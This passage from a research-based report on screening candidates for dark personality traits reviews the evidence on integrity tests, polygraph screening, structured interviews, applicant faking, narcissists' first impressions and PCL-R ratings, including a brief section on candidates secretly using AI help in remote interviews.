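| Software that detects faked patterns | From almost none to nearly all, depending on conditions | Finds fakers, most of whom lack the trait | Needs examples of faked answers to the same questionnaire |
| Games | Untested for dark traits | Weaker than an ordinary questionnaire answered honestly | Quick to take, costly to build |

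## Integrity tests and the polygraph

Some employers ask candidates directly about theft. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of integrity test. Overt tests ask what candidates think about dishonest behaviour, and some also ask what illegal or dishonest things they have done. Disguised tests use ordinary personality statements about qualities such as reliability and trustworthiness. Their publishers aim to predict a wider range of problems, including absence, drug abuse and violence as well as theft.

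One likely reason that candidates admit to wrongdoing on overt tests is that people who steal think stealing is normal. If a test asks what share of employees take goods home without paying, a thief who believes that 60 per cent do might say 40 to be safe, but would still stand out from an honest candidate who says 10. The dark factor D includes beliefs that justify harming others, and people have little reason to hide a belief that they take for common sense. Candidates may also fear that denying every small fault would look false, or expect the employer to find out anyway. These tendencies would not expose a manipulative candidate who knows exactly how other people see theft.

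### What the tests measure

Ones and colleagues suspected that disguised tests mostly measure the low end of a broad form of conscientiousness, meaning carelessness, irresponsibility and rule-breaking. *Personality variables related to integrity test scores*, a study of 180 college students, supports this. Conscientiousness was the best single predictor of scores on two integrity tests, one overt and one disguised, although many other traits were also related to the scores.

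The HEXACO model treats conscientiousness and Honesty-Humility as separate dimensions, and the dark traits are closer to low Honesty-Humility than to low conscientiousness. Overt tests should overlap with the fairness component of Honesty-Humility, because both concern stealing and cheating. Disguised tests should be better at detecting impulsive psychopathy, but a ruthless candidate who is also punctual and careful could pass one while answering honestly.

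### The dispute over validity

In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), Ones and colleagues combined 665 correlations covering 576,464 data points and estimated that integrity tests correlate at .41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. The tests also predicted misconduct. In studies that tested applicants and didn't rely on their later admissions, the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone.

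Other psychologists worried that this research relied on unpublished data from the companies that sold the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, therefore pooled only the 104 studies that met professional standards, about half of them written by test publishers. The table gives the average correlations from these studies, corrected for random error in the measure of behaviour.

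| What the test predicted | Studies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | All | .15 |
| Job performance | By test publishers | .27 |
| Job performance | By others | .12 |
| Misconduct | All | .32 |
| Misconduct | Measured by self-report | .42 |
| Misconduct | Measured by other people's reports | .11 |
| Misconduct | Measured by employee records | .15 |
| Leaving the job | All | .09 |

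The gap between .27 and .12 may reflect bias, since publishers benefit from good results and can leave disappointing ones unpublished. It may also arise because publishers know better which jobs suit their tests, while outside researchers try weaker tests. Authorship can't explain the whole dispute, since even the publishers' studies in the new analysis fell well short of .41.

The critics replied in the same journal. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and counted scales that were not integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) gave the publishers' side in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, stressing that the analysis had confirmed a meaningful link between integrity tests and misconduct. Van Iddekinge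 and colleagues stood by their results in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012).

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recalculated how well the common selection methods predict job performance. The two sets of integrity-test studies they used gave different results even before statistical correction. The uncorrected correlation was .25 in the studies taken from the 1993 analysis (7,550 people) and .11 in those from the 2012 analysis (7,104 people). Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for the fact that employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, raised these to .44 and .18.

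Sackett and colleagues averaged two conflicting estimates of the validity of integrity tests and arrived at .31, which doesn't settle which estimate is right. That average puts integrity tests level with tests of cognitive ability, above conscientiousness questionnaires (.19) and below structured interviews. Black and white candidates also differ much less on integrity tests (d = 0.10) than on cognitive ones (d = 0.79). However, the estimated validity varies so much between settings that it would be below .05 in about one in ten.

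### Two flawed ways of measuring misconduct

Employers screening for dark traits care more about misconduct than about job performance, and a test's correlation with misconduct depends heavily on who reports the misconduct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees steal. Half the thieves answer an overt test frankly, and it flags them. The other half deny everything and pass, along with all the honest employees. If a researcher asks the employees whether they steal, only the 100 frank thieves say yes, so the test correlates perfectly with self-reported theft. Its correlation with actual theft is .67. If the company catches 50 thieves, half of them frank and half secretive, the test's correlation with company records is .31.

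People who lie on both the test and the self-report make the test look more valid than it is, and undetected thieves count as honest employees when the test is checked against records. The true correlation may therefore lie between the .15 and .42 in the table. In the earlier example, where a screener flags 128 of 1,000 people to find the 40 who will behave worst, a test with a correlation of .15 would catch about 8 of the 40, and one with a correlation of .42 would catch about 16.

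### Faking by applicants

Candidates can see what an overt test is for, which may make it easier to fake. The nearest experimental evidence is the large drop in antisocial scores among Walker and MacCann's students. Disguised tests are less transparent, but they draw on conscientiousness, and in Röhner and colleagues' experiment conscientiousness scores rose when people imagined a job. Neither experiment used an integrity test, so both are only a rough guide.

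The 2006 meta-analysis found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness. If real applicants raised their scores on a disguised test by the same amount, a cut-off that rejected the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of current employees would reject only about 4 per cent of applicants.

Stakes also seem to affect validity. Ones and colleagues warned that studies measuring integrity scores and misconduct at the same time may overstate how well the tests predict misconduct in real selection. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, found correlations of .34 to .51 between integrity scores and admitted abuse among students and employees, but reported job applicants separately as an exception. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity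 Test Validity*, give most weight to studies that test applicants, follow them over time and measure misconduct by something other than self-reports.

### Ordinary misconduct and the abuse of power

Like the research on dark traits at work, the validation studies for both kinds of test cover everyday misconduct by ordinary staff, not the abuse of great power. The tests predict theft less well than disruption in general, which suggests that one serious kind of act is harder to predict than a broad pattern of misconduct. This is discouraging for a screener who fears a single catastrophic betrayal.

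Ones and colleagues also raised the possibility that integrity tests work less well in complex jobs. People in such jobs may be better at deceiving the test, which would make it weak, or their dishonesty on the job may be harder to detect, which would make a good test look weak. Both could be true for a post with great power.

### How a polygraph examination works

Integrity tests rely entirely on candidates' own answers. Security agencies have traditionally used the polygraph to check what candidates say, although US law sharply limits its use by other employers. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence for using the polygraph in security screening.

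The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while a person answers yes-or-no questions. None of these measures lying directly. Examiners rely on the theory that lying about something important produces a stronger bodily reaction. People differ in how strongly they react, so the examiner needs a baseline for each person.

*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes the comparison-question method as the most common polygraph format worldwide. The examiner mixes relevant questions, such as whether the person took a certain sum of money, with comparison questions, such as whether they have ever stolen a small object from work. Most people have done something of the kind and feel uneasy about denying it, so their reactions to the comparison questions serve as the baseline. In theory, truthful people react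 more strongly to the comparison questions, and liars to the relevant ones.

*Psychopathy and Detection of Deception in a Prison Population* (Raskin, 1975) describes one version of the scoring in detail. The examiner compares three pairs of questions on three bodily measures over at least three rounds. Three rounds give 27 comparisons, each scored from −3 (a much stronger reaction to the relevant question) to +3 (a much stronger reaction to the comparison question). A total of −6 or lower counts as deceptive, +6 or higher as truthful, and anything between as inconclusive. The possible range is −81 to +81, so an average of less than a quarter of a point per comparison, in either direction, can be enough for a verdict.

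The method's weak point is that a truthful person who fears a false accusation can react to the relevant question as strongly as a liar. Screening makes this worse because the questions are less specific. An examiner investigating a theft can ask about that theft, but one screening applicants has to ask something general, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information. Two people with the same minor lapse may disagree about whether it counts. General questions also resemble the comparison questions more closely, which makes any difference in reaction harder to interpret.

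Dark traits pose a further problem because whether someone is callous is not a fact that they can clearly lie about. A polygraph can at most help to check past conduct, and the Council found neither evidence nor an explicit theory linking admitted past behaviour, such as drug use, to future behaviour of a different kind, such as betraying secrets.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The Council measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results and 0.89 across seven sets from real criminal cases. In studies where the test wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of truthful people, the share of liars it detected ranged from 43 to 100 per cent.

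Nearly all this research concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and the Council thought it overstated accuracy even for those. Only one study examined real screening, with 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its index was 0.81, but its questions covered topics such as traffic convictions and bankruptcy, and it did not meet the Council's minimum standards. In several mock-screening studies, examiners who could tell that a person was lying could not reliably tell which question the lie concerned. A follow-up interview might then produce a trivial admission on the wrong subject and miss the serious one.

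To show what this means for security agencies, the Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. It expected the index to be lower in practice.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient, to spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 |

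On the suspicious setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. On the lenient setting, the test is right about more than 99.5 per cent of people, but 8 of the 10 spies pass and keep their access. As in the earlier calculations, the cause is the low base rate. Doctors can follow a crude screen with a more accurate test, but the Council pointed out that no such test exists for lying. It concluded that a failed polygraph should at most trigger a detailed investigation.

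Polygraph examinations may still be useful because people confess during them. Before the test, examiners often stage a demonstration, sometimes a deceptive one, to convince the person that the machine will expose any lie. The Council found no evidence that a working polygraph draws more confessions than an inert machine the person believes in. The benefit is therefore fragile, since it depends on people not knowing how weak the evidence for the polygraph is. Trained spies may be the least likely to believe in the machine, and officials who do believe in it may relax other precautions.

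### Whether psychopathic people beat the polygraph

Psychopathic people tend to have weak bodily reactions, so many examiners expected them to be able to lie on a polygraph undetected. Raskin tested this on 48 inmates of a Canadian prison, 24 of whom a researcher had classed as psychopathic from their prison files. A coin toss decided which inmates would steal $20 from an envelope in an off-limits room. All 48 then denied the theft, and anyone who passed the polygraph won $20, about 27 days' prison wages.

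All 12 guilty psychopathic inmates failed the test. Of the 12 other guilty inmates, 9 failed and 3 had inconclusive results. Two innocent men also failed, one psychopathic and one not. A likely reason the psychopathic inmates did not beat the test is that the examiner compares each person's reactions with that person's other reactions, so differences can show even in someone whose body is generally calm.

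Critics objected that the inmates had nothing to fear and that the examiners' verdicts did not rest on a blind reading of the charts. *The validity of lie detection with criminal psychopaths* (Patrick, 1987) addressed both points in a similar experiment, again with 24 psychopathic and 24 other inmates. Patrick added a threat that applied to the group and had the charts scored blind. Guilty psychopathic inmates were no harder to detect than other guilty inmates. Leaving out inconclusive results, the verdict was right for 87 per cent of the guilty but only 56 per cent of the innocent, compared with 91 per cent of the innocent in the earlier experiment. If 44 per cent of innocent people failed in the Council's example, about 4,400 loyal employees would fail.

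Other studies mostly agree. The Council cites a 1980 experiment that found no difference between psychopathic people, alcoholics and others. In a 1987 experiment, highly Machiavellian people reacted more strongly when guilty than when innocent, which should make them easier to catch. However, *Face and Voice as Social Stimuli Enhance Differential Physiological Responding* notes that David Lykken found weaker skin reactions in "sociopathic" people on a concealed information test. That test checks whether someone recognizes details known only to the culprit and investigators, so it is no use for ordinary screening.

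These samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage for psychopathic people. Even if one in five guilty psychopathic people could pass, all 12 in a sample would fail about 7 per cent of the time. Also, the inmates lied about one recent theft, while a candidate for a sensitive post would face general questions about their whole life. The Council warned against concluding that personality makes little difference. It was more concerned about deliberate countermeasures, since people can consciously alter every reaction the polygraph records, and those who pose a major security threat have the motive and resources to learn how.

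### Developments since 2003

The US Department of Energy, whose nuclear laboratories had prompted the review, later narrowed its polygraph screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* puts the number of employees subject to screening at 2,000 to 2,500 in 2006–2007, down from more than 20,000.

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) revisited the Council's findings after fifteen years, when supporters of the polygraph were claiming accuracy of 90 per cent or better. Even that accuracy would not justify mass screening. A test that correctly classified 90 per cent of spies and 90 per cent of loyal employees would catch 9 of the Council's 10 spies but also fail 999 loyal employees.

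Newer experiments still rely mostly on staged crimes. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Using Polygraph to Detect Passengers Carrying Illegal Items*, had volunteers pack drugs or a bomb in their luggage and lie about it. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* used a mock theft. Neither experiment recreates the situation of a candidate with a career at stake and years of conduct to hide.

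According to *Lie Detection*, a review of the available methods, physiological methods such as the polygraph detect lies better than people who judge by demeanour, but they fall well short of the certainty that a criminal court requires.

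## Interviews and first impressions

Almost every employer who screens candidates also interviews them. In an interview, the employer can ask about anything, but the candidate also has a chance to be liked. Which matters more depends largely on how much freedom the interviewer has.

### Structured and unstructured interviews

In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask whatever seems useful and form an overall opinion. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score each answer against written descriptions of poor, medium and excellent replies. The questions are usually about what candidates did in a past situation or would do in an imagined one.

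Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2019), in *Tell me sweet little lies*, built a typical interview for selecting psychology students. They collected real incidents in which students had done well or badly, for instance at teamwork or planning, and turned them into 20 questions. Two trained raters independently scored each answer from 1 to 5, then discussed it if their scores differed by two points or more.

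Sackett and colleagues, whose estimates for integrity tests appear in the previous section, estimated a correlation with job performance of .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones. No other method they compared had a higher correlation than structured interviews. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, about 64 of every 100 people who score above average in a structured interview will also be above average at the job, compared with 56 for an unstructured one. The correlation varies between settings, and for structured interviews it would be below .18 in about one in ten.

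These estimates are lower than the .51 and .38 that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett and colleagues thought earlier reviewers had corrected too much for the missing results of rejected applicants. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that the reasons for dropping this correction in studies of existing employees were mistaken. If they are right, the newer figures are somewhat too low. Structured interviews have higher estimates than unstructured ones in both sets.

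Unstructured interviews can also mislead the interviewer. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson had students predict other students' grades. Predictions based only on background information, such as earlier grades, were more accurate than predictions by people who had also interviewed the student. Some interviewees secretly picked their answers at random, and the interviewers didn't notice.

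All these figures are about performance, which the Dark Triad barely predicts. An interview could therefore predict performance very well and still pass most candidates who are ruthless.

### Why narcissists impress at first

Back, Schmukle and Egloff (2010), in *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?*, tested 73 psychology students who had just started university. Each student gave a brief introduction to the group, and everyone rated everyone else. Students higher in narcissism were more popular. The link was strongest for entitlement and the readiness to exploit people, the parts of narcissism that cause the most trouble later. Strangers who watched recordings of the introductions also preferred the more narcissistic students. Much of the appeal came from neat and showy clothes, a charming expression, confident movements and humour, all of which a viewer can notice within seconds.

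The advantage narcissists have in first impressions fades as people get to know them. In *Interpersonal and intrapsychic adaptiveness of trait self-enhancement*, Paulhus (1998) followed groups of students who met weekly. After the first meeting, students who overrated themselves struck the others as agreeable, competent and well adjusted. After seven weeks, the others rated them negatively. Leckelt, Küfner and colleagues (2015) found a similar decline over three weeks in *Behavioral processes underlying the decline of narcissists' popularity over time*, and traced it mainly to increasingly arrogant and aggressive behaviour.

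In *Self-presentation style in job interviews* (2013), Paulhus, Westlake and colleagues recorded simulated interviews and had other people rate the interviewees. Raters preferred the more narcissistic interviewees, largely because they promoted themselves more. When interviewees thought the interviewer was an expert, the narcissistic ones promoted themselves harder, while the others became more modest. The preference for self-promotion also put interviewees of East Asian heritage at a disadvantage, since they tended to present themselves more modestly. An interviewer who rewards confidence may therefore let in more narcissists and turn away people who were raised not to boast.

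An applicant's status also affects how much interviewers suspect them. In *Liar at First Sight?*, 247 mock interviewers judged the same applicant. They liked the applicant less and believed the applicant had faked more when they had learned beforehand that the applicant ranked lower on qualifications. A dishonest candidate with an impressive CV will probably face less suspicion than an honest one with a mediocre CV.

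Structured interviews seem to limit the effect of charm. In *Interviewers' Sensitivity to Impression Management Tactics in Structured Interviews*, 55 psychology students and 18 professional interviewers watched recordings of structured interviews with people who were trying hard to impress. The viewers' ratings depended much more on job-related skills than on attempts to impress.

### Who fakes in interviews

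Candidates fake in interviews by exaggerating real skills, inventing achievements or claiming other people's, hiding damaging facts, or flattering the interviewer and pretending to share their opinions. Melchers, Roulin and Buehl (2020) conclude in *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* that most applicants fake at least to some degree.

In *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions*, Bill, Melchers and colleagues (2020) asked 711 people to imagine that they were out of work and had an interview at an attractive organisation. The participants rated how much they would fake and how much they would promote themselves honestly, for example by pointing out real qualifications. Intentions to fake correlated positively with all three Dark Triad traits (.42 for Machiavellianism, .29 for narcissism and .21 for psychopathy) and negatively with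 Honesty-Humility (−.45). None of the four traits predicted honest self-promotion.

The figure for psychopathy is probably too low, because the scale had only three items and they didn't correlate well with one another. Correcting for random error in both measurements would raise it to about .30. The figure for Honesty-Humility may be too high, because that questionnaire includes a question about whether people would use flattery to get a promotion, which is nearly the same as asking whether they would flatter an interviewer.

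The situation had little effect on participants' intentions to fake. Some participants read that ten people were applying for one job, others that ten were applying for nine. Some were warned that the employer would contact three referees and exclude anyone who had lied. Personality explained 26 per cent of the differences in intentions to fake, and competition and the warning together added only about 1 per cent. In two smaller studies, one of 96 students and one of 114 mostly employed adults, competition had a small effect only on the students, and the warning had a small effect only on the employed group.

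People may behave differently in an interview than they say they would when imagining one. In *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, Bill and Melchers (2023) held simulated video interviews with 102 people, offered €50 to each of the best three, and asked everyone afterwards how much they had faked. Self-reported faking correlated .26 with Machiavellianism, .20 with narcissism and .15 with psychopathy, and only the first two correlations were reliably above zero. Honesty-Humility, the strongest predictor in the imagined interviews, had almost no correlation with faking (−.07).

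Dark traits didn't reliably help people in these interviews either. Interviewers' ratings correlated at .13 with Machiavellianism, .09 with narcissism and −.19 with psychopathy. With 102 people, the true correlation for Machiavellianism could plausibly be anywhere from about −.07 to .32, so a modest advantage is still possible. The result for narcissism seems to conflict with the preference that Paulhus, Westlake and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Bill and Melchers trained their interviewers and gave them written standards for each answer, which leaves less room for a general impression to affect the ratings.

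### What faking does to the score

To see how much people can improve their results, Buehl and colleagues interviewed 111 psychology students twice with the same 20 questions, at least ten days apart and in varying order. For the honest interview, students came in everyday clothes and sat in a departmental kitchen with a master's student who called them by their first names. For the other interview, they dressed formally, met a faculty member in a conference room, and tried to win a place on an attractive master's programme. The best 5 per cent in this interview received €50.

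Scores averaged 3.20 in the honest interview and 3.62 in the applicant interview, a rise of about one and a half standard deviations. One of the two interviewers, a faculty member, nodded more and kept less closely to the wording of the questions, but the gap was still 0.35 points after Buehl and colleagues allowed for this. In earlier experiments, Van Iddekinge, Raymark and Roth (2005) found a rise of about half a standard deviation, and Allen, Facteau and Facteau (2004) found none. Buehl and colleagues suggest that people in those experiments had less reason to be fully honest in the honest condition or to make an effort in the applicant condition.

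The table shows how well the scores from each interview correlated with three other measures.

| What the score was compared with | Honest interview | Applicant interview |
|---|---|---|
| University grades | .15 | .34 |
| Fellow students' ratings of academic performance | .01 | .24 |
| Self-reported helpfulness and commitment at university | .51 | .13 |

Trying to impress made the interview a better predictor of academic success, probably because students need some ability to work out what a question is about and construct a good answer in a few seconds. Students who improved more between the two interviews tended to have higher cognitive ability (r = .18) and to be better at identifying what each question measured (r = .16), though both correlations are weak.

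But the applicant interview revealed much less about the students' personalities. Four of the Big Five traits and the four parts of Honesty-Humility together explained 20 per cent of the differences in scores in the honest interview and only 5 per cent in the applicant interview. Eight predictors would explain about 9 per cent by chance among the 87 students with complete data, so the applicant interview gave no detectable information about personality. Part of the strong result for helpfulness may come from students describing themselves generously in both the honest interview and the questionnaire.

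When candidates fake, it may do little harm to an employer who only wants competent staff. It does a lot of harm if the employer is trying to detect callousness, because the interview still seems to work when the employer checks it against job performance.

Evidence from real interviews is mixed on whether faking helps candidates. Buehl and Melchers (2017), in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, asked 222 adults how much they had faked in past interviews and what share of those interviews had led to an offer or a further round. The amount of faking was unrelated to this success rate. People reported more faking if they were lower in Honesty-Humility (correlations between −.35 and −.45 for its four parts) or approved of faking (.58). The study relies on memory, and weaker candidates may fake more because they need to, which could hide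 a real benefit.

Buehl and Melchers also analysed 108 students from the experiment with the kitchen and the conference room. Those who reported more faking gained more from one interview to the other (r = .31). Faking didn't help students with higher cognitive ability or better social skills more than it helped the others. Most of these students had passed a strict university admission procedure, so they may have been too similar in ability for a difference to show.

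### What reduces faking

Bill and Melchers first asked 148 people which measures would stop them from answering dishonestly in an interview. For video interviews, people chose warnings that the employer would analyse what they said or how they said it for signs of lying. For face-to-face interviews, they gave high ratings to questions with checkable answers, and many suggested a friendly interviewer. Bill and Melchers then tested these ideas in three experiments, and none of the ideas worked. The table combines their results with earlier ones, most of which they review.

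| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Structured instead of traditional questions | Trying to impress raises scores less |
| Follow-up questions | More faking |
| A panel of interviewers | No difference |
| The future supervisor as interviewer | More insincere flattery |
| Warning that some questions can reveal lying | Less faking in a simulated interview |
| Warning that the employer will check references | Little or no effect |
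| Warning that software or experts will analyse the answers | No effect |
| Questions with checkable answers | No effect on intentions to fake |
| A friendly interviewer | No effect on intentions to fake |

The evidence behind several of these rows is thin. The results for panels and supervisors come from a survey of recent applicants, and employers may use panels for posts where people have more reason to fake. The results for friendly interviewers and checkable questions come from imagined interviews. In the simulated video interviews, people who got no warning reported so little faking (1.30 on a scale that starts at 1) that a warning could hardly have reduced it.

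One possible reason that follow-up questions increased faking is that a candidate who has exaggerated once may have to invent more details to keep the story consistent. Levashina and Campion had already argued that some parts of a structured interview may increase faking. Probing could still help interviewers judge a story, but they are poor judges. In a study by Roulin and colleagues that Bill and Melchers cite, interviewers detected between 12 and 19 per cent of faking tactics.

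Coding transcripts for details and logical structure does somewhat better. With this method, Roulin and Powell correctly classified at most 63 per cent of answers as faked or honest, and they don't consider it ready for employers.

Warnings about reference checks may fail because candidates choose their own referees. Bill and Melchers suggest that checkable questions need a source the applicant can't control. Many people also worry less about the interview than about what happens afterwards. When Bill and colleagues asked why people would not fake, 36 per cent of the reasons concerned exposure or its consequences. Only about a third of these mentioned being caught during or right after the interview, while more concerned being found out later at work.

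These experiments tested whether the threat of checking deters lying, not whether checking detects it. A reference check can still expose a lie when a warning hasn't deterred the candidate. Warnings may also make the employer less attractive. In the imagined video interviews, the two warnings about lie detection lowered ratings of the employer's attractiveness from 4.45 to about 3.7 out of 5, although this didn't happen in the simulated interviews.

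### Live AI help in remote interviews

Interviews are harder to fake than questionnaires partly because inventing a good answer within seconds takes mental effort. Software can now do most of this work. In 2025 the start-up Cluely advertised a program that follows a video call and shows the user suggested replies in a window that other participants can't see.

In *ChatGPT, can you take my job interview?*, Canagasuriam and Lukacik (2025) had 245 people record video answers to interview questions. They randomly assigned people to answer unaided, to read ChatGPT's answers aloud word for word, or to give ChatGPT their CV and adapt what it produced. Both groups with AI help scored considerably higher overall and on content, but no higher on delivery, and raters thought them less honest. There was no interviewer, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could use such help in a live conversation.

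In 2024 the company interviewing.io ran live technical interviews in which candidates secretly used ChatGPT. About 73 per cent passed when the interviewer took questions unchanged from a well-known online collection, but only 25 per cent passed when the interviewer had written new ones. No interviewer reported cheating. The samples were small, and the company sells interview practice. AI systems have also improved a great deal since then, so newly written questions may now help less.

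Structured interviews ask every candidate the same questions, which makes the comparison fair but also makes the questions easier to leak and the answers easier to prepare with a chatbot. Follow-up questions are less predictable, though a program that listens to the conversation can answer those too.

As with questionnaires, candidates who are bad at faking may gain the most from AI help. If everyone's answers sound equally good, interviewers may also rely more on manner, which favors narcissistic candidates. There is no direct evidence for either effect yet.

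Meeting in person is the simplest defence, and it also prevents impersonation. Google's chief executive said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round. In a Gartner survey of 3,000 candidates published that year, 6 per cent admitted posing as someone else in an interview or having someone else pose as them.

### Psychopathic offenders and conditional release

Prison release decisions are among the few real settings where researchers can compare a trained assessor's psychopathy rating with an official decision. In *Crime profiles and conditional release performance of psychopathic and non-psychopathic sexual offenders*, Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009) examined the files of 310 men who had served at least two years in a Canadian federal prison. They classed about 90 of the men as psychopathic on the PCL-R. These men had committed more offences than the others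 and did worse after release, yet were about two and a half times as likely to be granted conditional release.

If, for illustration, 50 per cent of the psychopathic prisoners and 20 per cent of the others were released, psychopathic men would make up 29 per cent of the prisoners but about half of those released.

Porter and colleagues suggested that psychopathic offenders use their skill at acting to persuade the people who decide. Since the study worked from files, it recorded who got out and not what happened at any hearing, so persuasion is an inference. Several other explanations are possible:

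- Conditional release in Canada takes several forms. Parole depends on a board's decision, but most federal prisoners who don't get parole leave under supervision after two thirds of their sentence, by law. Charm can't explain a release of that kind.
- People who break the conditions go back to prison and can later obtain release again. A group that fails more often therefore gets more chances to be counted as released.
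- The men came from one prison in the 1990s, and psychopathic and other prisoners there may have differed in sentence length or in the programmes they completed.

*Psychopathy, homicide, and the courts* (Häkkänen-Nyholm and Hare, 2009) reports findings consistent with those of Porter and colleagues. In 546 Finnish homicide cases, offenders with high PCL-R scores were more likely to be convicted of a less serious form of homicide and to get permission to appeal to the Supreme Court. Here too, the cases may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with manipulation.

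Even if charm explains only part of these results, they suggest that using a panel may not prevent interviewers from being misled. Parole boards have several members, read official files and know that the prisoner has committed serious crimes. Most hiring panels know much less about a candidate and have less reason to be suspicious.

### How the PCL-R uses records

A smooth manner helps a candidate in an ordinary interview but can count against them on the PCL-R, because the first of its 20 items is glibness and superficial charm. Other items cover grandiosity, pathological lying, lack of remorse, impulsiveness, living off other people and behaviour problems in childhood.

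The rater reads the person's records, which for a prisoner include police, court and prison files. The rater also interviews the person, usually for one and a half to two hours, about school, work, money, relationships, childhood and crime. Each item is then scored 0, 1 or 2 by how well it fits the person's life as a whole, for a total of 0 to 40. North American researchers usually class people who score 30 or more as psychopathic.

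A rater may score the PCL-R from records alone if they are detailed enough, but not from an interview alone. Suppose a man says in an interview that he left his last job on good terms, but his file shows that his employer dismissed him for stealing from a colleague. His career would seem ordinary from the interview alone, but with the file, his answer becomes evidence for the items on lying, remorse and failure to accept responsibility. The dismissal stays on file however well he acts, and a more convincing lie makes the contradiction stronger evidence.

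Most job candidates have no such file, and several PCL-R items concern criminal behaviour. Researchers can leave out a few items and adjust the total, or use a 12-item screening version designed for people both in and out of prison. In *Corporate psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) showed that PCL-R ratings are possible in companies by assessing 203 managers and executives on development programmes, 8 of whom (3.9 per cent) scored 30 or more. The companies tended to rate the higher scorers as good communicators and strategic thinkers but poor performers and managers.

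In research, when two trained raters score the same people on the Psychopathy Checklist, their totals typically correlate at about .87. Agreement can be much worse when someone with an interest in the result pays the rater. In *Does interrater (dis)agreement on Psychopathy Checklist scores in sexually violent predator trials suggest partisan allegiance in forensic evaluations?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2008) found 23 American cases in which experts for both sides had scored the same man. The agreement was only .39, and the differences usually favoured the side that had hired the expert.

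In *Are forensic experts biased by the side that retained them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files. Lawyers might choose experts who already lean their way, so the researchers led participants at random to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations on the PCL-R. The difference was smaller on an instrument that left less to the rater's judgement.

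The difference in agreement matters most near the cut-off. Suppose a man would average 26 points over many raters, and scores in his group have a standard deviation of 8. If agreement between raters is .87, a single rater's score is typically off by about 3 points, and the man has a 9 per cent chance of scoring 30 or more. If agreement is .39, the typical error is about 6 points, and the chance is 25 per cent.

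Hiring could produce the same drift in the opposite direction. An assessor may know that the board already favours a candidate, or may want more work from the recruiter who arranged the assessment. An organisation can reduce this risk by having two assessors score the candidate separately, without telling either which result it hopes for.

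## Ratings by colleagues, subordinates and referees

An assessor meets a candidate for a few hours, while colleagues may have worked with them for years. Psychologists collect what colleagues know through informant reports, which usually reword the candidate's questionnaire in the third person, so "I tend to manipulate others" becomes "she tends to manipulate others". Candidates may still influence the people who answer.

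### Why colleagues can see what a candidate hides

*Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, 2024) draws on two theories of when observers judge personality well. One is David Funder's realistic accuracy model, which has four steps. The person must do something that reveals the trait, and the observer must be in a position to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. If each step worked 80 per cent of the time, only about 41 per cent of judgements would be right. If a manager humiliates an assistant behind a closed door, the assistant sees it, the manager's boss doesn't, and a colleague who overhears may mistake it for high standards.

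Simine Vazire's theory compares how well people judge their own personality with how well others judge it. People know their own private feelings best, so they should be better at judging their own traits when these are hard to see and not considered especially good or bad. Others should be better at judging visible traits that reflect well or badly on someone, because most of us like to think well of ourselves. Dark traits reflect very badly on people but are only partly visible. Colleagues can see a manager threaten someone, but they have to guess whether he feels remorse afterwards.

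Both theories assume that people describe themselves sincerely. If a candidate knows he is callous and denies it, the screener has even more reason to ask someone else.

### How far self-ratings and informant reports agree

Rico-Bordera and colleagues pooled 24 studies in which 7,022 people rated their own dark traits and someone else rated the same traits in them. The two ratings correlated at .47 for psychopathy, .44 for narcissism and .41 for Machiavellianism. The differences between the traits are too small to say which one observers see best. Only one study covered sadism, and it found a correlation of .36 between Serbian students' ratings of themselves and their classmates' ratings of them.

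Agreement is lower on ordinary personality traits than on dark ones, averaging about .30. Rico-Bordera and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people have more reason to distort their answers about dark traits. They suggest that very undesirable traits are easier to spot. Another possible reason is that many of the samples were couples, who know each other unusually well. The results varied so much that a new study of psychopathy could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from .18 to .75.

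The table shows four of the samples, chosen to show how agreement varies with who does the rating.

| People rated | Who rated them | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 Croatian men | Their partners | .64 | .59 | .51 |
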